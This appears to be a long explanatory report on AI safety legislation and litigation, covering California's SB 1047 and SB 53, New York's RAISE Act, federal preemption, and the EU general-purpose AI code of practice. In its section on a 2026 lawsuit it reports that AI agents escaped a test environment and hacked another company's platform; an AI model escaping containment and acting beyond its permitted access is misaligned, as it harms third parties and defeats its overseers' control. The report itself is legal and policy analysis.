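Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, at first mainly to protect whistleblowers and create CalCompute. After the final report, he added requirements for AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

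Several things had changed since SB 1047, so the working group's mixed membership may not explain why SB 53 became law. SB 53 required much less of companies, and it followed the advice of experts Newsom had chosen, which made it awkward for him to refuse. Anthropic endorsed the bill this time, praising its disclosure requirements and contrasting them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. That description of SB 1047 is only partly fair. The bill did require a shutdown capability and annual audits, but Amodei's letter to Newsom had praised the safety protocols it required of companies as flexible documents "whose details are up to them".

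SB 53 included several changes Anthropic had sought in 2024 and the legislature had refused. Developers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, as the company had asked, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The whistleblower rules cover fewer people than the 2024 bill would have, and operators of computing clusters don't have to check their customers.

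But SB 53 also left out the main part of the company's proposal, which was to make a developer liable for a catastrophe if its safety plan was poor. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, but not for choosing weak safeguards. In August 2024, Amodei had warned that transparency rules alone would let companies declare "very weak" practices and face little more than public disapproval.

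### New York and the audit laws

In New York, one of the RAISE Act's two main sponsors was Alex Bores, an Assembly member with a master's degree in computer science who had worked at the software company Palantir. He could discuss the bill's technical definitions without relying on a lobbyist to explain them. But a technical background doesn't determine how a legislator votes. Jacqui Irwin, a former systems engineer, was one of seven Democrats to vote against SB 1047 in the California Assembly.

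New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governors of New York often agree to sign a bill only if the legislature promises to change it in a second bill, known as a chapter amendment, and Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December. The agreed changes cut the fines, brought much of the law closer to SB 53, and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

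This procedure is hard for outsiders to follow because the governor's lawyers and the legislature's leaders negotiate the changes in private, after the public votes. A researcher who read the bill that passed in June and checked that Hochul had signed it would still have had the wrong text.

Few legislators have Bores's training, and many depend on others for technical drafting. NPR reported in 2026 that Google had been supplying legislators with text for bills. The practice is common, and SB 1047's sponsors also helped to write that bill. The important difference is whether other people can find out who helped. The committee analysis of SB 1047 named all three sponsors on its second page, and anyone can compare Anthropic's requests with the amendments that followed. If a company sends a draft privately and the legislator who introduces it doesn't disclose its source, opponents and researchers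 don't know whose interests to look for in the definitions.

After the veto of SB 1047, the policy writer Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, suggested splitting it into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. California legislators did much the same. SB 53 dealt with whistleblowers and transparency in 2025. It doesn't require audits, but two laws on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, followed in September 2026.

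Both SB 813 and AB 1405 came from legislators who knew the subject. Jerry McNerney, who introduced SB 813, has a doctorate in mathematics. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced AB 1405, chaired the committee that had made audits compulsory in SB 1047. Her bill, as introduced in 2025, would have required auditors to enrol with the state. In 2024, Amodei had worried that audits under SB 1047 might distract from safety if the state implemented them badly. With separate bills, legislators could work on that problem without reopening the whole argument about catastrophic risk.

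## After a law passes: agency rules, court challenges and federal override

After a governor signs a bill, an agency may still have to fill in the details, a court may strike down part of it, and Congress may override it. SB 1047 never became law, but its text assigned work to a state agency, and its opponents had prepared constitutional objections before the final vote.

### How an agency makes a rule

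An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added to SB 1047 a power to update the bill's two computing thresholds. The final text limited this power by requiring the Government Operations Agency to aim the thresholds at models posing a significant risk of critical harm. The agency also had to consider how much computing had gone into known dangerous models, any similar federal thresholds, and advice from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies.

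SB 1047 didn't exempt the agency from California's Administrative Procedure Act, so each update would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. The agency publishes the proposed rule, its reasons and the studies it relied on.
2. Anyone can send written comments for at least 45 days.
3. If the agency then makes a substantial change, it allows at least 15 more days for comments on the change.
4. The agency summarises the relevant objections and, for each one, either changes the rule or explains why it won't.
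5. The Board of Frontier Models approves or rejects the rule.
6. The state's Office of Administrative Law checks that the rule is clear and necessary, and that the agency had the power to make it.
7. People affected by the rule can ask a court to strike it down.

SB 1047 itself added the fifth step. Federal agencies usually follow a similar sequence of notice, comment, reasoned response, final rule and judicial review. A court reviewing a threshold would ask whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the steps, looked at the evidence and gave sensible reasons, not whether the court would have picked the same number.

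The board would have brought technical knowledge into the process. Its nine members were to include experts in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, two academics who worked on AI, and one member each from the open-source community and the AI industry. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have ruled out most employees of leading AI companies, since they usually own shares in their employer. Under the bill, members could not take instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them could dismiss them at any time.

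In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a group of trade associations objected that the agency could revise definitions under "ambiguous guidance". The letter overstated this power, since the agency could change only the two computing figures. But the complaint about ambiguity was fair, because two honest officials could read "significant risk" differently and reach very different thresholds.

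Rinehart (2024), an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, gave a more general reason to worry in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*. He was responding to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which had said that the same bill could turn out excellent or terrible, depending on whether well-intentioned people or idiots interpreted it. Rinehart replied that well-intentioned agencies also stretch their powers. The Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco under its authority over "drugs" and "devices", and the Supreme Court stopped it in 2000. This is a good argument against vague delegations of power, but it has less force against a power to change two numbers.

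The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several concessions to opponents of SB 53, including removing the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. Under the law as passed, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. A researcher who thinks the threshold of 10²⁶ operations now misses too many leading models has to convince the department and then wait for another bill, rather than comment on a proposed rule.

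### Federal agencies after *Loper Bright*

From 1984, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal courts accepted the responsible agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they can find an agency's view persuasive but don't have to accept it. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan used a hypothetical AI law as an example of a statute that would inevitably leave gaps, and asked whether Congress would want judges to fill them.

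Suppose Congress required safety tests for "advanced AI systems" without defining the term, and the Commerce Department decided that it included any product built on a large model. Before 2024, a company challenging this would have had to show that the department's reading was unreasonable. Now it only has to convince a judge that another reading is better. A ruling might take years, and the judge might know little about machine learning.

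Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still avoid this problem by expressly giving the decision to an agency, for example in a law that covers systems "above a threshold that the Secretary sets by regulation". A court then checks that the agency stayed within that grant and reasoned properly. Courts also still give weight to an agency's findings of fact, such as whether models of a certain size can help people make pathogens. People who want federal agencies to supply the technical detail therefore need to get the delegation into the statute.

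Relying on an old statute is riskier. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, using its information-gathering powers under the Defense Production Act of 1950. A company could have argued that a Korean War statute about military supplies didn't give the department that power, and a court wouldn't have had to accept the department's view. No court had to decide, because President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025.

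The decision doesn't bind California's courts when they interpret state law. Those courts had long treated an agency's reading of a statute as advice, but deferred more to rules that the legislature had expressly delegated to the agency. SB 1047's thresholds would have been rules of that kind.

### Comments that an agency can use

A useful comment on a proposed rule identifies a specific clause, supplies evidence the agency doesn't have, and offers replacement wording that the statute allows. Agencies don't count comments as votes, and a thousand letters warning that AI is dangerous give them little help in setting a numerical threshold. If a researcher submits data showing that three models below a proposed threshold passed a test of dangerous biological knowledge, the agency has to respond, and a court may send the rule back if it doesn't. Someone who doesn't raise an objection during the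 comment period may also be unable to raise it in court later.

In April 2025, Anthropic sent the Commerce Department a comment on the "diffusion rule", which limited exports of AI chips and sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in the middle tier could get the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips without a licence. Anthropic supported the rule but argued that smugglers could exploit this allowance, and asked the department to lower it. It also suggested letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more chips through agreements between governments.

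On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the whole rule. Anthropic's comment was a specific, well-informed attempt to improve the rule, but the new administration didn't want the rule at all. The department also didn't have to respond to the comment, because Congress has exempted export controls from the usual rule-making procedure. Researchers would do well to check for such an exemption before spending weeks on a comment.

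Anthropic had more success with a less formal process. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 10,000 responses. In its response, Anthropic urged the government to keep its ability to test models for national security risks. The plan, published that July, assigned this testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed U.S. AI Safety Institute. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own, but others had asked for much the same thing, so the overlap doesn't prove that its response influenced the plan. The plan created no legal duties, so it didn't require any company to submit a model for testing.

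### Whether SB 1047 made NIST guidance compulsory

Guidance can look like a rule, particularly when a statute refers to it. In a published letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that SB 1047 "requires firms to adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and NIST, and that this guidance didn't exist yet.

The current version at the time was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 3 July. It required developers to "consider applicable guidance" from NIST, the Frontier Model Division and other reputable bodies. Lofgren misread this as a requirement to adhere to the guidance. Her claim would have been close to correct in the spring, when the bill required developers to "implement" a category of guidance that included NIST's publications and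 industry best practices. She mentions industry alongside NIST, which suggests that she or her staff were working from the older text.

In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener disputed only the claim that the guidance didn't exist, pointing out that NIST had just issued a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models. He left out the easier answer, which was that the bill used the word "consider". Eight members of Congress, including Lofgren, then wrote to Newsom. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, Gandhi told them that the bill would not make NIST's guidance a requirement. But Gandhi also wrote that NIST had "released guidance" with detailed recommendations in July, without mentioning, as Wiener had, that it was a draft.

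Lofgren could have made the better argument that a cautious company might follow NIST's recommendations even though it didn't have to. In a lawsuit over reasonable care, the Attorney General could have used a developer's departure from them as evidence of carelessness.

The final bill created a similar problem with the state's own guidance. It required the Government Operations Agency to publish guidance every year that included "more specific components of, or requirements under" developers' duties. California law forbids agencies to impose general requirements without going through the rule-making procedure, and lawyers call requirements imposed that way "underground regulations". If the Attorney General had sued a developer just for ignoring the guidance, the developer could have argued in its defence that the guidance was an underground regulation. The board's approval of the guidance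 wouldn't have replaced the public comment period.

### The First Amendment objection

Rinehart wrote that people in technology "aren't often legally conversant". His evidence was about a dozen conversations with people campaigning for SB 1047. Only one of them knew about what he called the First Amendment problems with all AI regulation, and that person had read about them in Rinehart's own work. This is an anecdote from an opponent of the bill, and Rinehart doesn't say how many of the people were researchers. Some technical critics had made a similar argument without using the legal term. For example, Jeremy Howard's view that the government should never stop anyone from publishing a list of numbers is a free-speech argument.

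The First Amendment objection to restricting open models rests on court decisions about software. Around 2000, federal appeals courts held that the amendment protects computer code. One of them still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. California could have defended SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases in the same way, and critics could have answered that the ban stopped scientists from sharing their work. Model weights are a harder case than ordinary code because nobody can read billions of weights to learn from them, as programmers do with code.

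SB 1047 would also have required companies to produce safety protocols, audit reports and assessments of the harms their models might cause. On 16 August 2024, the day after the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee, a federal appeals court ruled on another California law, which required online businesses to report on the risk that children would see harmful material on their sites. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on controversial speech and act as censors for the state.

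Supporters of SB 1047 could have replied that its reports were about weapons and cyberattacks, not lawful speech, and that courts are more tolerant of factual disclosures about a product's safety. But a forecast of the "nature and magnitude of critical harms" is less factual than an ingredients list. That argument was probably the strongest form of the free-speech objection, and it could also be used against later transparency laws. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing in part that the law compels speech.

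Rinehart focused on the shutdown duty, writing that requiring a kill switch "inherently involves the First Amendment". That seems too strong. Being able to turn a model off doesn't silence anyone, although a government order to turn off a popular chatbot might. It also isn't clear that a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia v. Character.AI* said she wasn't prepared, at that stage of the case, to hold that it was. A law that restricts speech can still survive if the state has a strong enough reason and the restriction fits that reason closely. Preventing mass casualties is about as strong a reason as a state can have, so the argument would have been mostly about whether the shutdown duty fit that purpose closely enough.

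Rinehart also thought the bill probably conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law. He didn't explain how, but he probably meant the clause that required operators of computing clusters to give the Attorney General records on request. The federal law restricts when some online services can give customers' records to the government without a subpoena or similar order.

### The interstate-commerce objection

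The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state can't discriminate against businesses from other states, or impose burdens on interstate trade that clearly outweigh the local benefits. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. In its letter of 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 failed the balancing test because its burdens were "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil".

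The firm cited *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which a majority of Supreme Court justices supported keeping the balancing test, but didn't mention that California won. The state had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians ate came from outside the state. If California can change how farmers in Iowa keep pigs, it has a reasonable case for setting safety conditions on AI models sold to Californians.

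Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo gave a better reason to doubt the benefits in a letter of 19 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. If California stopped a developer from publishing a dangerous model, someone in another state could publish a similar one, and Californians could download it. The argument is weaker for the largest models, because few companies could afford to train them and most of those companies would want to do business in California.

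The pork law applied to sales in California, but as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out, nothing in SB 1047 required a developer to do business in California or have any other connection there. This was still true of the final text, which defined a developer only by the training it carried out. The definition of critical infrastructure did mention effects "in the state", but that limited only one kind of harm.

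Wiener nevertheless told Lofgren on 11 August that the bill's duties were triggered "by doing business in California", and Gandhi wrote much the same. The bill contained no such condition. A court might have read one into it, because California's courts presume that state laws don't apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature makes that clear. It could have read the ban on dangerous releases as covering releases to Californians. It would have had more trouble with the duties that applied before training if a Texas company trained its model on computers in Texas. Wiener presented the question as settled, though the bill's text left it open to legal dispute.

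Andreessen Horowitz made two conflicting arguments against the bill. It argued that the bill unlawfully reached beyond California, and also that developers could escape it by leaving the state. The first objection would mostly disappear if courts limited the law to conduct inside California, but if they didn't, moving to Texas wouldn't help developers escape it. California's legislature could have avoided the dispute by adding one sentence. New York's legislature did so in the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, limiting the act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

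### Federal override

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also expressly forbid states to regulate a subject, or regulate it so thoroughly that courts conclude states may not regulate it too. Section 22609 of SB 1047 said the law wouldn't apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", which would have been true without the clause.

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tried to stop states from regulating AI before Congress had acted. He directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with those laws. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.

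The order didn't repeal any state law, because a president can't do that alone. A company that stopped complying with SB 53 because of the order would still have been breaking the law. The task force has to persuade judges, and on interstate commerce it would have to deal with California's victory in the pork case. The Communications Commission would have to show that Congress gave it power over AI, and since *Loper Bright* courts don't have to accept the commission's opinion on that.

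Congress could override state AI laws, which the order couldn't do. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on 4 June. For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards.

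Some state laws are easy to classify as regulating either development or use. The draft would override a law requiring tests before training, but not a rule about how employers use AI in hiring. It probably wouldn't override negligence law either, because that applies to everyone and doesn't "specifically" regulate AI. AB 2013 is harder to classify because it concerns training data, but the duty to publish arises when a company offers its system to Californians. Trahan's office said the draft would override AB 2013.

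The same office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". According to Roll Call, the bill doesn't distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. A researcher who read only the office's summary might think SB 53 would continue in some form, but the draft would replace it with federal duties. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. States can now add protections to whatever Congress requires, but the draft would stop them from adding any on development, even if the federal rules proved too weak.

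The bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in the Senate seems to go further. According to Stan, it would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators hadn't agreed on how much power the government should have or who should test the models. No text had been published, so it was unclear which state laws would survive.

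Neither proposal was close to passing when the Senate began its last week before the midterm elections. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published on 28 September, reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one about electricity costs. Companies still have to follow the state laws in the meantime, because drafts and negotiations do not override them.

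### The suit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing the most advanced AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), and Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the next day that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

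The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, an old and very broadly worded law that prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. According to Bot Mutiny, they challenge five practices, including the development of superintelligence and of AI that improves itself. They start with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform. They also quote statements by the companies and their leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

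These statements are good evidence that the companies knew about the risk, but they don't show that developing AI is illegal. To prove an "unlawful" practice, the plaintiffs must show that the companies themselves broke another law. Hacking laws generally require a person to act knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to show if an agent escaped by accident. An "unfair" practice doesn't have to break another law, but California's courts disagree about how to define unfairness. One common test weighs the harm against the benefits.

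The nonprofits also have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to prove that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it held that a medical association could sue an insurer after diverting staff time to respond to the insurer's policy. The nonprofits could likewise argue that they have spent money responding to AI, but money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. The title of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say* suggests that lawyers doubted this kind of case even before the nonprofits filed it.

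The companies may argue that California has already decided how to regulate frontier AI, since SB 53 requires safety frameworks and doesn't ban development. But although a 1999 decision bars using the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted, failing to ban conduct is not the same as permitting it. A judge could still decline to act on the ground that a choice this large belongs to legislators.

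If the plaintiffs win, the court can order the companies to stop the practices it finds illegal, and punish them for contempt if they disobey. It might also issue a temporary order before the trial. It can't award the nonprofits damages, and only public prosecutors can seek fines under this law. The court also can't set up a licensing agency or bind companies that aren't part of the case, so developers elsewhere could carry on. The law might not cover work done in other states either, because the California Supreme Court has refused to apply it to some conduct outside the state, even by a California company.

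An injunction must also be clear enough that a company can tell when it is violating the order. An order to stop "developing superintelligence" would raise the same problems of definition as a statute, but there would be no legislature or agency to resolve them. A judge could more easily write and supervise a narrow order, such as a ban on testing agents that can reach the open internet. That would address the July incident but fall far short of the freeze the nonprofits want.

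## Drafting the EU code of practice

Thirteen experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Most had backgrounds in computer science or AI governance, and only two were lawyers. Some researchers therefore wrote the text themselves, whereas those who wanted to change SB 1047 had to persuade a legislator, a committee or an agency.

### The duties behind the code

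The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. The first, in Article 53, applies to all of them. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

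Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the criteria, and the Commission is to update the criteria as the technology changes.

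These duties leave most practical questions open, such as how many tests are enough and who should run them. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared. The idea of a code seems to come from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" and asked for "mandatory self-regulation" instead.

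A code can spell out the Act's duties but can't add to them. For example, Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the final code sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Article 56 calls for codes that cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so a code may contain further promises, but breaking one of those is not in itself a breach of the Act. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for infringing "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", which do not include the code.

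### Does following the code create a presumption of conformity?

*An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, a guide from the drafting period, said that following a code would serve as a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. Legal commentary on the first draft repeated the claim.

The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for compliance with harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The next sentence reads "Compliance with European harmonised standards grants providers the presumption of conformity", to the extent that the standards cover the duties in question. Article 55 has a nearly identical paragraph. Because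 the drafters used different words for codes and standards in neighbouring sentences, the Act can't reasonably be read as giving a code the effect of a standard.

Suppose the Commission suspects that two companies did too little to test whether their models could help with cyberattacks. The first followed a harmonised standard on testing, so the Commission must presume that it complied and needs evidence to overturn that presumption. The second followed the code and can offer this as evidence of compliance, but the Commission judges the evidence case by case and presumes nothing in the company's favour. For now, no company can be in the first company's position. When the code came into use, the Commission had not yet requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models.

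The legislature confirmed this reading in Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, where it described codes as having "limited legal effect" and added that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The relevant sentences in Articles 53 and 55 have been the same since 2024, so the guide's claim was already a misreading when it appeared.

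The mistake matters most to a company that thinks signing makes it safe. A signature is only a promise to follow the code, so a company that signs and then neglects its tests can't rely on its signature. Signing still has advantages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises signatories "increased trust", and the Commission has said it will concentrate on whether they keep their commitments. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine. The official English sentence is missing its verb ("shall also into account"), and it doesn't specify whether the commitments should lower the fine or whether breaking them could raise it.

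### The thirteen chairs

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, set up four working groups and chose their chairs and vice-chairs, whom it did not pay.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
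| 3. Technical measures against systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

The two lawyers, law professors Peukert and Castets-Renard, wrote the rules on copyright. Oliver, Bommasani, Samwald, Bengio, Rajkumar and Reuel are technical researchers. Bengio had also signed the professors' letter in support of SB 1047. Schaake had made law as a member of the European Parliament, though she isn't a lawyer.

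None of the nine people who wrote the safety rules was a lawyer. They got legal advice from the AI Office, which would later enforce the Act. The Office could warn them early about clauses it would never accept, but its lawyers worked for the regulator and had their own interest in what the code said, so their advice was no substitute for an independent legal review. The chairs didn't always write what the Commission wanted.

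The AI Act hardly mentions this arrangement. Article 56 lists "independent experts" among the groups that "may support the process", though the experts wrote every draft. Unlike the committees that write European standards, the chairs did not have to seek consensus, and they adopted some rules that most participants disliked.

### Drafts and comments

The AI Office invited people to take part on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. It received 427 responses to its first consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September. Drafts followed on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July.

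Participants sent written comments through an online platform after each of the three drafts. The chairs combined the comments, discussed the main points at online plenary meetings, and wrote the next version. Unlike people who comment on most proposed American regulations, participants had no right to a reasoned response, so a researcher might never find out why a suggestion had disappeared between drafts.

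The AI Office also invited companies that provide models to separate workshops with the chairs. Everyone else met the chairs mainly at four plenaries, where only a few people could speak. The chairs could also agree to private meetings with anyone who asked.

The structure changed with every version. The second draft was 66 pages, up from 36, and added "key performance indicators", which the final text doesn't have as a separate layer. The third draft came as four documents with 18 commitments, 16 of them for models with systemic risk. The final safety chapter cut those 16 to ten. The AI Office had planned to appoint one chair to keep the groups consistent but never did, and their work became less consistent. The single code became three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as "separately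 authored".

### How the two professions worked together

The chairs have disclosed little about how they worked with lawyers. All signed a declaration that forbids them to reveal details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written permission. The drafts give some indication. In the third draft, the two law professors' section on copyright was in dense legal language, and the transparency section came with a form for companies to fill in. The safety section ran to 61 pages and had drawings, a glossary, summaries of changes and material for future recitals. Computer scientists often document software this way. The format helps engineers who have to apply the text, but it makes it harder for a lawyer to tell which sentences commit a company to something and which only explain.

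A copy of the safety chapter on a website run by the Future of Life Institute opens with a statement from the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs, who describe themselves as "independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking". These technical researchers don't list law, but they describe the chapter's legal effect more accurately than some of the legal commentary does. They write that it specifies "a way of complying" with some of the Act's duties, and Article 55 does let a provider comply by other adequate means.

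### The list of systemic risks

Under the final safety chapter, a company first writes a framework for managing systemic risks. For each model, it then identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't. It sends the AI Office a report on the model before release. The analysis, decision and safeguards all depend on identifying the risks, because a company won't test for a risk it hasn't identified.

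The first draft named six types of systemic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. But the Act already defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread widely through products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

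The chairs couldn't change that definition. In a box added to the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that the definition was in the Act and suggested that some of the chairs' discussion of it might belong in the Office's own guidelines. The chairs saw a list of dangers as the natural starting point for a safety plan, but the AI Office saw part of that list as interpreting a statutory term, which it wasn't sure a voluntary code should do.

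Automated AI research was the easier item to fix. Faster research could lead to harm but isn't a harm in itself. Under Article 56, codes should identify the type and nature of systemic risks and, separately, "their sources". The final text treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, which fits the Act better and still requires companies to consider it.

The treatment of discrimination caused a much larger argument. The third draft kept four compulsory risks (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and moved discrimination to a list of optional ones. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a code was narrowing the law they had passed.

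Both sides could find support in the definition. A company can discriminate against thousands of job applicants with a simple model, so discrimination doesn't look "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced ones. But the definition expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and equal treatment is a fundamental right in the EU. A very capable model used by thousands of employers could also discriminate in ways and on a scale that a simple one couldn't. Technical evidence could inform this dispute over wording but not settle it.

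The final chapter keeps the four compulsory risks and also requires companies to follow a structured process to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights. A signatory that never considered discrimination would break its commitment, but it might not if it considered discrimination and gave reasons for leaving it out. Leading members of Parliament accepted the result as a compromise that kept the Act's core protections, although the company makes the first judgement about which additional risks to include.

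### Outside evaluators

Many AI safety researchers think developers shouldn't be the only people to test their models. A company under pressure to release a product may stop looking for problems too early, and outsiders may know about dangers its staff have missed. The chairs tried to put outside testing into the code.

| Version | Evaluation by outsiders |
|---|---|
| First draft | Companies would ensure meaningful independent assessment, as appropriate |
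| Third draft | Companies would obtain an independent assessment before release, unless the model counted as sufficiently safe |
| Final text | Outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or the company can't find a qualified evaluator |

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't require them to involve anyone else. Industry groups therefore objected that compulsory outside testing went beyond the Act. A recital in the Act refers to adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A company can read "or" as letting it choose. The chairs could answer that "as appropriate" means the right method depends on the model, and that the code may specify when an internal test is not enough.

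The chairs' reading seems defensible, mainly because the code is voluntary. A provider that wants to do all its own testing can decline to sign and try to convince the Commission that its methods are adequate. The objection would be much stronger if the Commission required outside testing of every provider, whether or not it had signed.

Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, so the final text lets a company go without an outside evaluator if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after advertising publicly for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The exception is sensible, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The AI Office must decide whether such a search counts as genuine, and the chairs could do little to settle that in advance.

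### Delay, access and vagueness

The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The chairs finished ten weeks late, and companies had about three weeks to study it before their duties began on 2 August. The delay did less damage than it might have, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year. The original timetable was also unrealistic. It gave unpaid experts nine months from the Act's entry into force to produce the first code of its kind, and the AI Office spent the first two months on recruitment and consultation.

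Civil society groups complained that the separate workshops gave AI companies too much influence. Article 56 gave the AI Office some support for holding them. It allows the office to invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up of codes", while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Providers also know their models best, and only they can sign. But the same article requires the AI Office to aim for a code that takes account of "all interested parties, including affected persons", and nothing in it requires private workshops. When the final text appeared, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." She was inviting companies to sign, but the remark probably did not reassure the critics.

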